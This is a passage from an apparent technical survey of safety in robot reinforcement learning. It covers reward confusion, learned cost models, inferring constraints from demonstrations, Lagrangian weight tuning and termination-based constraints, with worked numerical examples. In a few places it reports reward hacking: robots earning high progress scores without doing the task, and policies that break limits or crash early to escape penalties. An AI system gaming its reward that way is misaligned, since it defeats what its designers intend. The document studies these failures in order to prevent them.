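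This is causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies what people care about. For example, the fetch robot might have driven slowly in the clips where it kept good clearance. A reward for driving slowly would then predict the raters' choices well, and the trained robot might creep past people at five centimetres. No clip shows this behaviour, so the accuracy test can't reveal the error. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a similar case from a video game, where the coin is always on the right and the player learns to run right instead of collecting it.

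The problem also occurs with human raters. Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colours of the road and the grass in their driving game. The car coped when either colour changed, but did much worse when both did. The reward model had probably learned to associate grey with road and green with danger.

Missing information makes the confusion worse. When Tien and colleagues hid the food's position from the reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task. Similarly, if the fetch robot's reward model receives joint angles and speeds but not people's positions, it can learn only proxies for the robot's distance from people.

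*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a related case in which a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table. The robot's software has no term for distance to the table, so it may attribute the push to something else. The method estimates how well any available explanation fits and treats a poor fit as a warning that a term is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used physical corrections and demonstrations, with a small set of possible terms. The warning is less likely to appear with a neural network, which can find some explanation for almost any choice.

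Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. Removing irrelevant inputs helped greatly in the reaching task but not in feeding, where the misleading quantity was relevant to the task. Penalizing the policy for straying from the recorded behaviour worsened the results. In the scratching task, performance improved dramatically when they gave the reward model a ready-made signal for whether the robot had scratched the itch. It would similarly make sense to give the fetch robot's reward model a measured clearance, but the designer would have to think of clearance first.

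Engineers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did, or use inspection tools to look for errors in the reward. New comparisons let raters mark down the creeping robot, but only after it has already crept past a person, at least in simulation.

### General reward models for robots

Collecting comparisons for every task is slow, so researchers have built general reward models that score a video of any robot against its instructions. Many learn mainly from the robot's progress through the task. *RoboReward* (2026) used 45,072 training examples, each labelled from 1 to 5 for progress by the end. *Robometer* (2026) predicts progress and success for every video frame and adds automatically generated comparisons, with no additional human preferences. According to *TrustRoboReward* (2026), scoring progress alone is inherently vulnerable to reward hacking,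 which means earning a high score without doing what people wanted.

A score for progress or success can miss safety violations. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated robots for events such as contact forces above 200 newtons, nearby objects pushed more than 5 mm and carried objects tilted by more than 15 degrees. On kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs included at least one violation. On tabletop tasks, even policies with success rates above 90% had violations in 18% to 28% of their runs. Some of these violations were minor, and no people were present, but a reward based only on success would have scored the unsafe successful runs as highly as the safe ones.

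Tian and colleagues tested reward models directly on videos of real robots that human evaluators had scored. They compared three models: one trained on expert recordings and artificially spoiled copies, one that prompted GPT-5 to score the video, and one fine-tuned to predict progress. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as the evaluators. On tasks with tools, they did so for 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate video, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave the run a high reward.

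Written descriptions made no significant difference to the GPT-5 version, but adding videos of real failures improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. When the examples also included low scores for the moments when things went wrong, accuracy rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues tested three later models in 2026, and the best scored 56% at recognising collisions, compared with the expert's 74%. Newer models have come out since, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

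Cameras can't measure force, so some of the problem may be missing information rather than missing examples of failure. Tian and colleagues reply that the human evaluators spotted these failures from the same kind of video. They are more open to the suggestion that engineers should write formal rules for rewards instead of learning them, and expect written rules and learned rewards to complement each other.

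*CLIFT* (2026) describes a reward model for humanoid robots that aims to score safety and quality as well as progress. A vision-language model proposes several sets of scores for each video, and a small number of human comparisons determine which set to keep for training. This method uses human judgement without requiring much labelling, but it still combines safety, quality and progress into one score.

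Comparisons can also train a policy to follow a written definition of safety. Fan and colleagues used their measured limits to label robot runs, then trained a policy directly on pairs of better and worse runs. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. This is a useful gain, but the policy learned only about the hazards on their list, since the comparisons could not add others.

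## Learning the safety limit separately from the task

Lin and Brown's simulated robots did well when the comparisons reflected only safety, which suggests asking people about safety separately from the task. Designers can fit a cost function to the answers and train the robot to keep the cost under a limit. They can also infer the limit from what careful demonstrators never do. In both cases, the learned limit may be wrong, which can be as dangerous as a penalty weight that is too small.

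### Two kinds of safety label

The approach comes from work on language models. In Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a 2024 method by Dai and colleagues, people judge which of two answers is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmless. They also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. As Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) explain in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, the method fits separate reward and cost models to these judgements, then trains the language model to earn high reward while keeping cost below a limit.

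A comparison shows which answer is more harmful, but both answers might be acceptable, or neither. The safe-or-unsafe label supplies the missing reference point. Li and colleagues, who use both kinds of label for robots, treat the second as a comparison with an imaginary run whose cost is exactly at the limit. If that run has a learned cost of 0, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$P(\text{run is labelled safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat C}}$$

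where Ĉ is the learned cost of the real run. A run with a cost of −2 has an 88% chance of a "safe" label, and one with a cost of 2 has a 12% chance.

The problem is harder for robots than for language models. Gong and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat a language model's answer as a single decision, while a robot makes a long series of decisions that affect one another. Small errors in a learned cost can add up over a run.

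### Finding the unsafe moment in a run

If somebody labels a whole run unsafe, the software still has to infer which steps were unsafe. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) divide each run into segments and have an evaluator label each segment, marking it unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. They aim to learn a cost of 0 or 1 for each step from these labels, and they assume that the designer already knows how much total cost to allow.

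In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. This product becomes tiny in long segments, which makes training unstable. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the whole segment has a 0.004% chance. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier outputs the share of a situation's appearances that were in safe segments. The software assigns the situation a cost of 1 if this share is below half.

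Suppose the fetch robot passes an empty doorway 20 times in safe segments and 30 times in segments where it later crowds somebody. Only 40% of those passes are in safe segments, so the software wrongly counts the doorway as unsafe. If the evaluator never overlooks a violation, an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so the software can't wrongly count it as safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, given feedback on every possible situation, a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost. The policy is more cautious than necessary, but shorter segments reduce the extra caution.

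They tested the method on 11 simulated tasks, replacing the human evaluator with a script with access to the true cost. On seven tasks, the method reached roughly 80% of the performance of the best run trained with the true cost. To save labels, they requested them only for runs with enough unfamiliar situations. In one comparison, this took about 1,950 queries and worked better than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

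However, the tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every step, because the robot touched the obstacles so briefly. The simulated highway tasks did too, because an untrained car drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe. These tasks are the most similar to avoiding people, and they need the most laborious kind of labelling.

### Training on safety labels without fitting a cost

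Two recent methods omit the cost model to keep errors in a learned cost from affecting the policy. Both train only on recorded runs, so the robot doesn't have to try anything dangerous.

Gong and colleagues collect comparisons of how well the robot did the task, plus a safe-or-unsafe label for each recorded segment. Training starts from a policy π_ref that imitates the recordings. Each segment then gets a score for how much more likely the new policy π is to take the recorded actions:

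$$\psi = \beta \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here β is a scaling factor. If β and γ are both 1, and the new policy is twice as likely to take each of three recorded actions, the score is log 8. Applying the formula for safety labels to the score minus the average score gives a probability that the segment is safe. If the average is 0, this probability is 8/9, or 89%. Training maximizes agreement with the task comparisons while requiring the average probability assigned to the correct safety labels to be at least δ.

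Raising δ makes the robot more cautious. In a simulated task with a flying drone, increasing δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit, while the task score fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. Gong and colleagues give detailed results for 17 simulated tasks. Their method exceeded the limit on three of them. A version of Safe RLHF adapted for robots exceeded it on 12, although it often had higher task scores.

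They also ran a small test in which real people labelled recordings of simulated cars at an intersection and during a U-turn. This is one of the few direct comparisons between asking people separate questions and asking them for one overall judgement.

| Training feedback and method | Safe runs | Relative task preference |
|---|---|---|
| Task comparisons and safety labels, no cost model | 85% | 1.00 |
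| One overall preference | 77% | 0.91 |
| Adapted Safe RLHF | 63% | 0.87 |

The evaluators didn't know which method had produced each run, but they watched only ten runs per method for each of three training seeds. If that means 60 runs per method over both tasks, the gap between the first two rows is about five runs, which could easily be chance. The first method also used more information about each pair, with two safety labels as well as a preference. The results favour asking about safety separately, but they don't establish how much it helps.

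Gong and colleagues' proof of safety at deployment is also narrower than they suggest. It shows that a policy that classifies enough recorded segments correctly will probably classify new segments from the same source correctly. But a trained robot produces its own runs, which may look quite different from the recordings.

The other method repairs an existing policy. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy trained to imitate high-reward runs, whether or not those runs were safe, and adjusts it using 100 safe runs and only 20 unsafe ones. For each moment in a safe run, training makes the recorded action more likely relative to one that the current policy proposes. For each moment in an unsafe run, it does the reverse. An additional term trains the policy to imitate the safe runs so that it can still do the task. When Verma and colleagues removed this term, task performance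 collapsed within 10,000 training steps.

The method's assumption that the policy's own proposal is riskier than an action from a safe run is often wrong. Late in training, the safety labels still contradicted it in about 62% of cases on one task and 38% on another. The repaired policies nonetheless stayed within the cost limit on 11 of 12 simulated tasks, where the original policies had costs between 1.9 and 9.8 times the limit. Some repaired policies kept nearly all of their task performance, but the score of a ball-shaped robot that had to run fast fell from 0.95 to 0.41. The labels came from costs built into the simulated tasks, so the results are only weak evidence of how well human labels would work.

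### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A cost model can rank and label every run correctly and still be wrong about whether a policy meets a limit on average cost. Suppose the fetch robot may spend an average of 20 steps per run too close to people. It spends 5 steps too close in each of nine runs, then gets stuck in a crowd in the tenth and spends 200. The average is 24.5, so the policy breaks the limit.

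Now suppose a learned cost, with its limit at 0, gives −1 to each of the nine good runs and 6 to the bad one. This cost agrees with every comparison and every label, but its average is −0.3, which is below the limit, so the policy appears to be safe. Further training would do little to correct this. At a cost of 6, the model already assigns the "unsafe" label a probability of 99.75%, so raising the cost would hardly improve the fit.

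Li and colleagues argue that this is a common problem because safety costs are heavy-tailed, with a few runs having far higher costs than the rest. One violation often leads to others, as when a robot that has hit an obstacle remains among obstacles. Li and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry fits tend to produce more symmetrical cost distributions, which underestimate the average cost and make the policy too risky.

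Their remedy is a dead zone, a margin δ that pushes the learned costs of unsafe runs further above the limit. (This δ is unrelated to the one in Gong and colleagues' method.) Write ε = 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one, and σ for the function that turns a difference in cost into a probability. Training then minimizes the average of

$$-\,\varepsilon \log \sigma(-\hat C) - (1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(\hat C - \delta)$$

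Setting δ = 0 gives the ordinary fit. With δ = 1, training treats an unsafe run with a cost of 1 as borderline and pushes its cost up nearly twice as hard as it would with δ = 0.

To prove that this makes the tail heavier, suppose the two fits start from the same costs and use the same learning rate, which must be below 4. After one step, the extra push from the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher cost than it would have without the dead zone. The cost is still higher after the next step, because each step preserves the order of costs and the dead zone adds another push. By induction, this holds after every later step, so the share of runs above any given positive cost is larger with the dead zone.

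This result is limited because the proof assumes that training can adjust the cost of each run independently, whereas updating a neural network changes many costs at once. The proof also shows only that the tail is heavier than before, not that it is heavy enough. In the crowd example, if a dead zone of 1 raised the cost of the bad run from 6 to 7, the average would still be −0.2.

Li and colleagues adjust δ while the policy trains by comparing the share of runs that the model classifies as unsafe with the share that evaluators label unsafe. This adjustment wouldn't help in the example, where both shares are already 10%. The method can therefore correct the average, but it isn't guaranteed to.

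The method did well in the paper's experiments. The table shows three simulated tasks in which a small robot has to reach a target, push a box or press a button, and each collision adds 1 to the cost. Each cell gives the average true cost, with the task return in brackets.

| Task and cost limit | True cost known | With dead zone | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Chirra and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
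| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

Across these three tasks and three walking or running tasks, policies trained with the dead zone had average costs within the limit on all six, while those trained with the ordinary fit exceeded it on five. The button task shows why accuracy is a poor test of a learned cost. The ordinary model classified 82% of runs correctly and the dead-zone model 80%, but only the ordinary model led to a policy that broke the limit, and that policy was safe according to the model's learned cost.

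The last column is less informative about Chirra and colleagues' method than it seems. Li and colleagues attribute the method's excessive caution to feedback on longer stretches, but Chirra and colleagues labelled single steps on the goal and push tasks. In their own test on a goal task with a cost limit of 40, the robot had a cost of 35.1 and a return of 24.7.

A simpler remedy is to keep the ordinary fit and tighten the limit. When Li and colleagues tried this on the goal task, collisions fell, but the balance between safety and return was worse than with the dead zone. They also object that a designer wouldn't know how much to tighten the limit, because its true value is hidden in the labels. The size of the dead zone, δ, also needs to be chosen with care, since 0.1 was too small to help much and 2 made the robot too cautious.

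The labels for the robot tasks were again simulated and contained no mistakes. Each task used 20,000 queries. At the three to five seconds per pair that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed, answering them would take 17 to 28 hours, and it would probably take longer because these runs are much longer than the contractors' clips. Most of the recordings also came from an agent trained with the true cost, so a designer who doesn't have the true cost would need another source of informative runs.

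### Inferring limits from safe demonstrations

Labelling requires somebody to recognize unsafe behaviour. Inverse constraint learning instead looks for rewarding actions that competent demonstrators avoid. If the operators who drive the fetch robot by remote control always go round a waiting area, even though going through it would be shorter, the software may infer that they have a rule against crossing it.

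One could use inverse reinforcement learning to look for an ordinary reward that explains the detours, but Lindner and colleagues prove two propositions about why this can fail. Both proofs use a small example that can be restated with corridors. The robot must choose between corridors A and B, and to limit noise in each, it may use each for at most half of its trips. The only safe policy is to choose at random with equal probability.

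The first proposition is that any reward inferred from a demonstrator under such limits can also make an unsafe policy optimal. In the example, the reward has to be equal for both corridors, because otherwise the demonstrator would always use the better one. Even with more demonstrations, always using corridor A would therefore earn as much reward as using both, although it breaks the limit.

The second is that there may be no single penalty that explains two demonstrators with different tasks but identical limits, even if their rewards are known. Suppose the first demonstrator has no preference between the corridors and the second gains an extra point from using B, but both must still choose at random. The shared penalty would have to be the same for both corridors to explain the first demonstrator, and one point higher for B to explain the second.

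These examples depend on limits that call for randomness, so they don't rule out a large penalty for a collision that must never happen. A more ordinary problem is that inferred penalties are the right size only for the rewards they were inferred from. If those rewards change, a penalty can become too small, as the hand-set weight did when deliveries doubled in value.

Lindner and colleagues therefore infer the limits directly. They describe each demonstrator's policy by its average totals of measured quantities, such as seconds spent close to people. If two policies both respect limits on these averages, any mixture of them does too. The averages of all such mixtures form the convex hull of the demonstrations, and the robot may use any policy whose averages lie inside it.

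For example, suppose three operators have the following averages per run.

| Operator | Seconds within half a metre of people | Seconds above 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 |

The convex hull is a triangle, and its sloping side is the inferred limit:

$$\frac{\text{seconds close}}{4} + \frac{\text{seconds fast}}{6} \le 1$$

A policy that averages 2 seconds close to people and 3 seconds at speed is allowed. One that averages 3 seconds of each isn't, although it may be safe if the true rules are separate limits of 4 and 6 seconds. The software can't determine whether those are the true rules, because the demonstrations are equally consistent with the stricter rule. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

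The guarantee is exact if every demonstrator is safe, the true costs are weighted sums of the measured quantities, and the averages are known. If the averages are estimated from recorded runs, the policy may slightly exceed the limit, and halving that excess requires about four times as many runs. A single careless demonstrator can also undermine the guarantee. If a fourth operator averages 20 seconds close to people, the hull extends to 20 seconds. Because the limits apply to averages, a policy inside the hull can still exceed them in a single run.

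Lindner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-way intersection. The artificial drivers had different goals and speed preferences, which the method could not access, but they all shared the same limits. In one test, the method learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In another, it learned among cautious drivers and then drove among aggressive ones.

The hull method was safe in all the tests and achieved high returns after about 200 demonstrations. With few demonstrations the hull was small, and the training algorithm sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then stopped before the intersection, where it was safe but made no progress. Reward inference usually avoided crashes, but it broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely, especially on the new task. Copying the best demonstration worked better than the hull in familiar conditions,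 but it did poorly on the new task and was unsafe among aggressive drivers.

The limits carried over to new traffic because they apply to outcomes. Time spent too close to other cars counts the same way when those cars drive aggressively, but the policy has to be retrained to keep that time low.

### What the inferred limit marks

Many methods infer a constraint on individual states instead of averages. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods recover the unavoidable-failure set rather than the failure set. If failure means touching somebody, the failure set contains the states where the robot is touching them, and the unavoidable-failure set contains the states from which no action can prevent contact.

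A competent demonstrator never enters either set, so demonstrations can't distinguish them. Qadri and colleagues first prove that forbidding one set leads to the same best policies as forbidding the other. They then consider an idealized version of the learning process. It starts with a learner that ignores safety and acts randomly enough to visit every state. A classifier compares how often the learner and the expert visit each state *s*, and its best estimate of the cost is

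$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\text{how often the learner visits } s}{\text{how often the expert visits } s}$$

The cost of a state is 0.69 if the learner visits it twice as often as the expert, and infinite if the expert never visits it. The proof assumes that the expert also acts randomly enough to visit every state outside the unavoidable-failure set, so the states with infinite cost are exactly those in that set.

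Real demonstrations don't cover every safe area. If the operators never have a reason to drive behind the reception desk, the classifier will mark that area as forbidden too. Demonstrations of many different tasks reduce the problem. In an experiment with about 200 tasks, Qadri and colleagues inferred constraints for a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The inferred constraints resembled the sets of states from which failure was unavoidable, which they had computed separately, with errors where the demonstrations were sparse.

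They compared an agile car with a sluggish one. For the agile car, which could turn and change speed quickly, the inferred set was almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest earlier researchers thought they were recovering the failure set because they mostly studied agile robots.

The difference matters when somebody moves a learned limit to another robot. Suppose a light robot and a heavy one both approach a person at 1.0 m/s and take 0.1 seconds to react. The light robot has the brakes from the earlier example and needs 0.25 m to stop. The heavy one slows by only 1 m/s each second and needs 0.60 m. Limits inferred from their demonstrations would differ accordingly, even though both operators followed the same rule against hitting people.

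If the light robot gets the heavy robot's limit, it is too cautious. At a gap of 0.25 m it may move at only 0.61 m/s, although it could stop from 1.0 m/s. If the heavy robot gets the light robot's limit, the result depends on how the designer uses it. If the robot only starts braking when it reaches the limit, it hits the person at 0.84 m/s. If it trains under the limit, it can learn to brake early enough to avoid the forbidden states. It then keeps slightly more distance than necessary, with less than a centimetre extra in this example.

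Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the inferred limits forbid. This would approximate the failure set, although in the example it would just return the light robot's limit. They also suggest learning the constraint from quantities that don't depend on how the robot moves.

Chirra and colleagues had already done something similar with labels. They trained a cost function on one simulated robot, leaving out that robot's speed and acceleration, and used it to train a robot with a different body. On a task with a cost limit of 40, the second robot averaged a cost of 37.3 when trained with the learned cost function and 40.9 when trained with the true one. Its return was somewhat lower with the learned function. Labels probably help here because an evaluator can mark the collision itself, while safe demonstrations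 contain no collisions.

For some problems, a separate constraint may be unnecessary. Qadri and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth that, for certain classes of constraints, inferring a constraint from a single task reduces to ordinary reward inference, which is simpler to implement. This is compatible with Lindner and colleagues' propositions, since the first requires a limit that only a random policy can meet and the second requires two tasks. Reward inference may be enough for a robot with one permanent job and a constraint in one of these classes. A hospital that plans to move its robot from cups to laundry has more reason to keep the limit separate.

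### Reading and correcting a learned limit

A limit learned separately from the task can't always be inspected. The methods of Gong and colleagues and Verma and colleagues leave no separate limit to examine, because the safety labels affect only the policy's weights. An auditor has to test the robot's behaviour, and a designer who finds a mistake has to change the data or settings and retrain the policy.

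A fitted cost is easier to examine. With Chirra and colleagues' method, an engineer can give the model any situation and see whether it assigns a cost of 0 or 1. The engineer would see the mistake at the doorway and could correct it with labels for shorter segments. Li and colleagues' costs are harder to interpret because they have no physical unit. An engineer can check whether a run's cost is above or below 0, but a cost of 6 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a cost of 3.

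The limits that Lindner and colleagues infer are inequalities in measured quantities, so people can read them directly if the quantities are familiar. They can also spot conclusions that make no sense. Suppose Carla's runs were missing from the example. The convex hull would shrink to the line between Ana and Ben, and the inferred rule would require exactly

$$\frac{\text{seconds close}}{4} + \frac{\text{seconds fast}}{6} = 1$$

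A robot that never came close to anyone and never drove fast would break this rule. The software cannot determine that less of either is harmless, but a safety engineer would see this immediately and replace the equals sign with "at most". With dozens of quantities and hundreds of inequalities, such mistakes would be much harder to find.

People can also correct a readable limit while the robot works, the kind of feedback Xie and colleagues propose for their robot waiter. Suppose a diner wants some minimum clearance, and the software has to learn only how much. If the diner pushes the robot away at 0.6 m, the software can rule out every value up to 0.6 m. If the diner later beckons it from 0.6 m to 0.4 m, no single clearance fits both corrections. The designer can then look for what changed, such as whether the robot was carrying hot soup.

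## Training a robot under an explicit limit

A training algorithm must enforce the limit on cost, whether an engineer wrote the limit or software inferred it from demonstrations. The most common algorithms subtract a weighted cost from the reward, as an ordinary penalty does, but they keep adjusting the weight until the measured cost meets the limit.

### Adjusting the weight

Suppose the fetch robot may spend an average of one step per run within half a metre of a person. Training repeats four steps:

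1. The robot completes a batch of runs with its current policy, and the software measures the average cost.
2. The software subtracts the limit from that average.
3. It multiplies the difference by a step size and adds the result to the weight, which can't fall below zero.
4. It updates the policy to increase the reward minus the weighted cost.

In symbols, the third step is

$$\lambda_{new} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

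where λ is the weight, η the step size, *C* the measured cost and *d* the limit. With a limit of 1, a measured cost of 3 and a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. If it was 0.5, the robot now loses 0.7 for each step too close to somebody. A batch with an average cost of 0.5 would lower the weight by 0.05.

When the designer sets a limit on cost, the software finds the weight on cost that meets it. If deliveries become more valuable, the software raises the weight until the cost is back at the limit. If the designer fixed the weight instead, they would have to accept whatever cost resulted. Even the final weight the software finds can't replace the limit, because policies that break the limit may score just as well at that weight.

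The weight can easily overshoot because the policy takes several updates to respond to it. In this invented example, a weight of 0.8 would eventually hold the cost at 1.

| Update | Measured cost | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2.6 | +0.16 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.8 | +0.08 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.06 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
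| 7 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.1 | +0.01 | 0.76 |

At the fourth update the cost equals the limit, but the weight is too high, so the robot keeps getting more cautious. By the eighth update, the weight is too low and the cost is above the limit again.

The weight can also rise much faster than it falls. If an untrained robot has an average cost of 50, one update raises the weight by 4.9. Since the cost can't go below zero, the weight can fall by at most 0.1 per update, so undoing that increase takes at least 49 updates. During that time the robot may learn to avoid people by hardly moving.

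Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine simulated tasks, training each method with five random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The standard multiplier method finished above the limit on four tasks, three times by less than 2 and once by 5.5. Their own method adds a correction whenever the policy is over the limit. The correction is smaller where slight changes to the policy have a large effect on cost, because a large correction there would overshoot. This method finished within the limit on all nine tasks but was sometimes too conservative. On one running task it had a return of 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while another method stayed within the limit with a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3.

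### Reducing the swings

Another remedy comes from control engineering. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight with a PID controller, which sums three terms. The first accumulates past excesses, as the ordinary update does. The second is proportional to the recent excess, and the third responds when the cost is rising. In the example above, the second term would shrink as the cost approached the limit, so less weight would remain to cause an overshoot.

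A designer can also give the robot an incentive to stay well below the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most penalty methods act only after a violation, which makes training unstable near the limit. If *C* is the cost, *d* is the limit and *x* = *C* − *d*, their penalty is *x* above the limit and α(e^(*x*/α) − 1) below it. With α = 1 and a limit of 1, reducing the cost from 1 to 0.5 improves the score by 0.39, but a further reduction to 0 adds only 0.24. This shrinking benefit is meant to keep the robot from becoming so careful that it never finishes the task. They acknowledge that the method may still reduce the best achievable reward.

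*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the multiplier with a term proportional to log(*d* − *C*), where *d* is the limit and *C* is the cost. This term is added to the objective and falls steeply as the cost nears the limit. The logarithm is undefined when the cost is over the limit, as it is for most untrained policies, so the method uses a temporary limit slightly above the current cost. If the true limit is 1 and the cost is 3, the temporary limit might be 3.1. The temporary limit then falls with the cost until it reaches 1.

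### What an average limit permits

Suppose the fetch robot completes 99 runs without a violation and commits 100 violations in the next one. It averages one violation per run, so it exactly meets a limit of one on the average. A robot that commits one violation in every run has the same average, so the limit does not distinguish between the two.

Limiting the share of time steps with a violation doesn't prevent this. Kim and colleagues call such a limit a probabilistic constraint and use it for events that a robot should avoid at every step. If each of the 100 runs lasts 100 steps, both robots violate the rule in 1% of steps. In training, Kim and colleagues divide the permitted share by 1 − γ to get a limit on the expected discounted sum of costs. With γ = 0.99, a share of 1% becomes a limit of 1.

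In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per run. They compared a limit on the average cost with a limit on the average excess over the budget, which counts a run with a cost of 30 as 5 and a run with a cost of 10 as 0. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,000 runs each time.

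| Limit and training | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, standard policy | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, policy trained for many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess, policy trained for many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess, policy trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

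The second policy stays within the limit of 25 on average, but more than a third of its runs exceed it, and those runs average nearly twice the limit. Limiting the excess greatly reduced these violations, but it also lowered the return by 9% or 18% compared with the standard policy, depending on how the car was trained.

With a budget of 1, the robot with one terrible run has an average excess of 0.99, while the robot with one violation per run has an excess of 0. A limit on conditional value at risk applies instead to the average over the worst runs. The worst 5% of runs average 20 violations for the first robot and one for the second.

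Every policy in the table except the standard one received the remaining budget as an input. The car starts with 25 and subtracts each cost as it occurs, so it can act more carefully at the same spot when it has 1 left than when it has 20. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained the versions that had to handle many budgets with starting budgets between 0 and 30, so a designer can change the budget later without retraining. If the budget covers a whole day, however, a robot that has been careful all day may have enough left to crowd somebody in the evening.

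For the worst hazards, a designer may want a limit that applies at every step, with no violations allowed. Liu and colleagues trained their water-carrying robot under such limits. Kim and colleagues found it difficult to achieve a permitted share of zero violations, because policies act partly at random during training, so they used a small positive value instead.

### Ending the reward at a violation

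Training can also enforce a limit at each step by taking away later rewards. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, used this approach, known as constraints as terminations, for a four-legged robot with an arm in simulated lunar gravity. For soft limits, the software calculates a termination probability δ at each step:

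$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\text{excess over limit } i}{\text{largest excess seen in training}}\right)$$

When the robot violates a limit, it keeps a fraction 1 − δ of its reward for that step and all later ones, though the simulation can continue. For hard limits, such as a ban on falling, any violation removes all later reward.

For example, the soft limit on body speed is 0.25 m/s, with a maximum termination probability *p* of 0.25. If the largest excess so far is 0.5 m/s, moving 0.1 m/s over the limit gives δ = 0.05. The policy acts 50 times a second, so after one second at that speed the robot keeps 0.95^50, or about 8%, of its later reward.

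The method works with a standard training algorithm and doesn't need a separate estimate of future violations for each limit. However, since δ depends only on the worst violation at each step, a robot that breaks three limits at once is penalized no more than if it had broken only the worst of them. A robot may also learn to violate a soft limit slightly if the task reward is large enough.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out a less obvious problem, which is that the method can cancel ordinary penalties. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 0.6 for heavy motor use. The software multiplies the total by 1 − δ:

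| Situation | Task reward kept | Motor penalty kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation, δ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Soft violation, δ = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Hard violation, δ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for motor use shrinks during a violation and disappears in a hard one, however much power the robot uses. This is especially unhelpful because aggressive movements tend to both use a lot of power and break the limits on joint torque and speed. In this example the violation still lowers the total. But if the motor penalty were 1.5, the total would be −0.5 without a violation and 0 with a hard one, so the robot would gain by breaking the limit. Robots that crash early to avoid further step penalties exploit the same kind of loophole.

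The remedy is to make every reward term zero or positive. Instead of penalizing the legs' power use *P*, in watts, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues reward low power use with

$$0.5\, e^{-P/450}$$

The bonus for saving power is 0.5 at rest and 0.18 at 450 watts. Smooth movement and good stability earn bonuses in the same way. The power bonus also shrinks during a violation, so the robot still has less reason to save power then. But because no term is negative, a violation can never increase the return by cancelling a penalty.

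To find out what the soft limits contributed, they trained a second policy without them, keeping the same reward and hard limits. They tested each policy on 5,000 simulated robots for ten seconds, on softer ground than in training. The table shows the share of time the robots spent over each limit.

| Soft limit | Trained with soft limits | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
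| Leg joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Unusual leg posture | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
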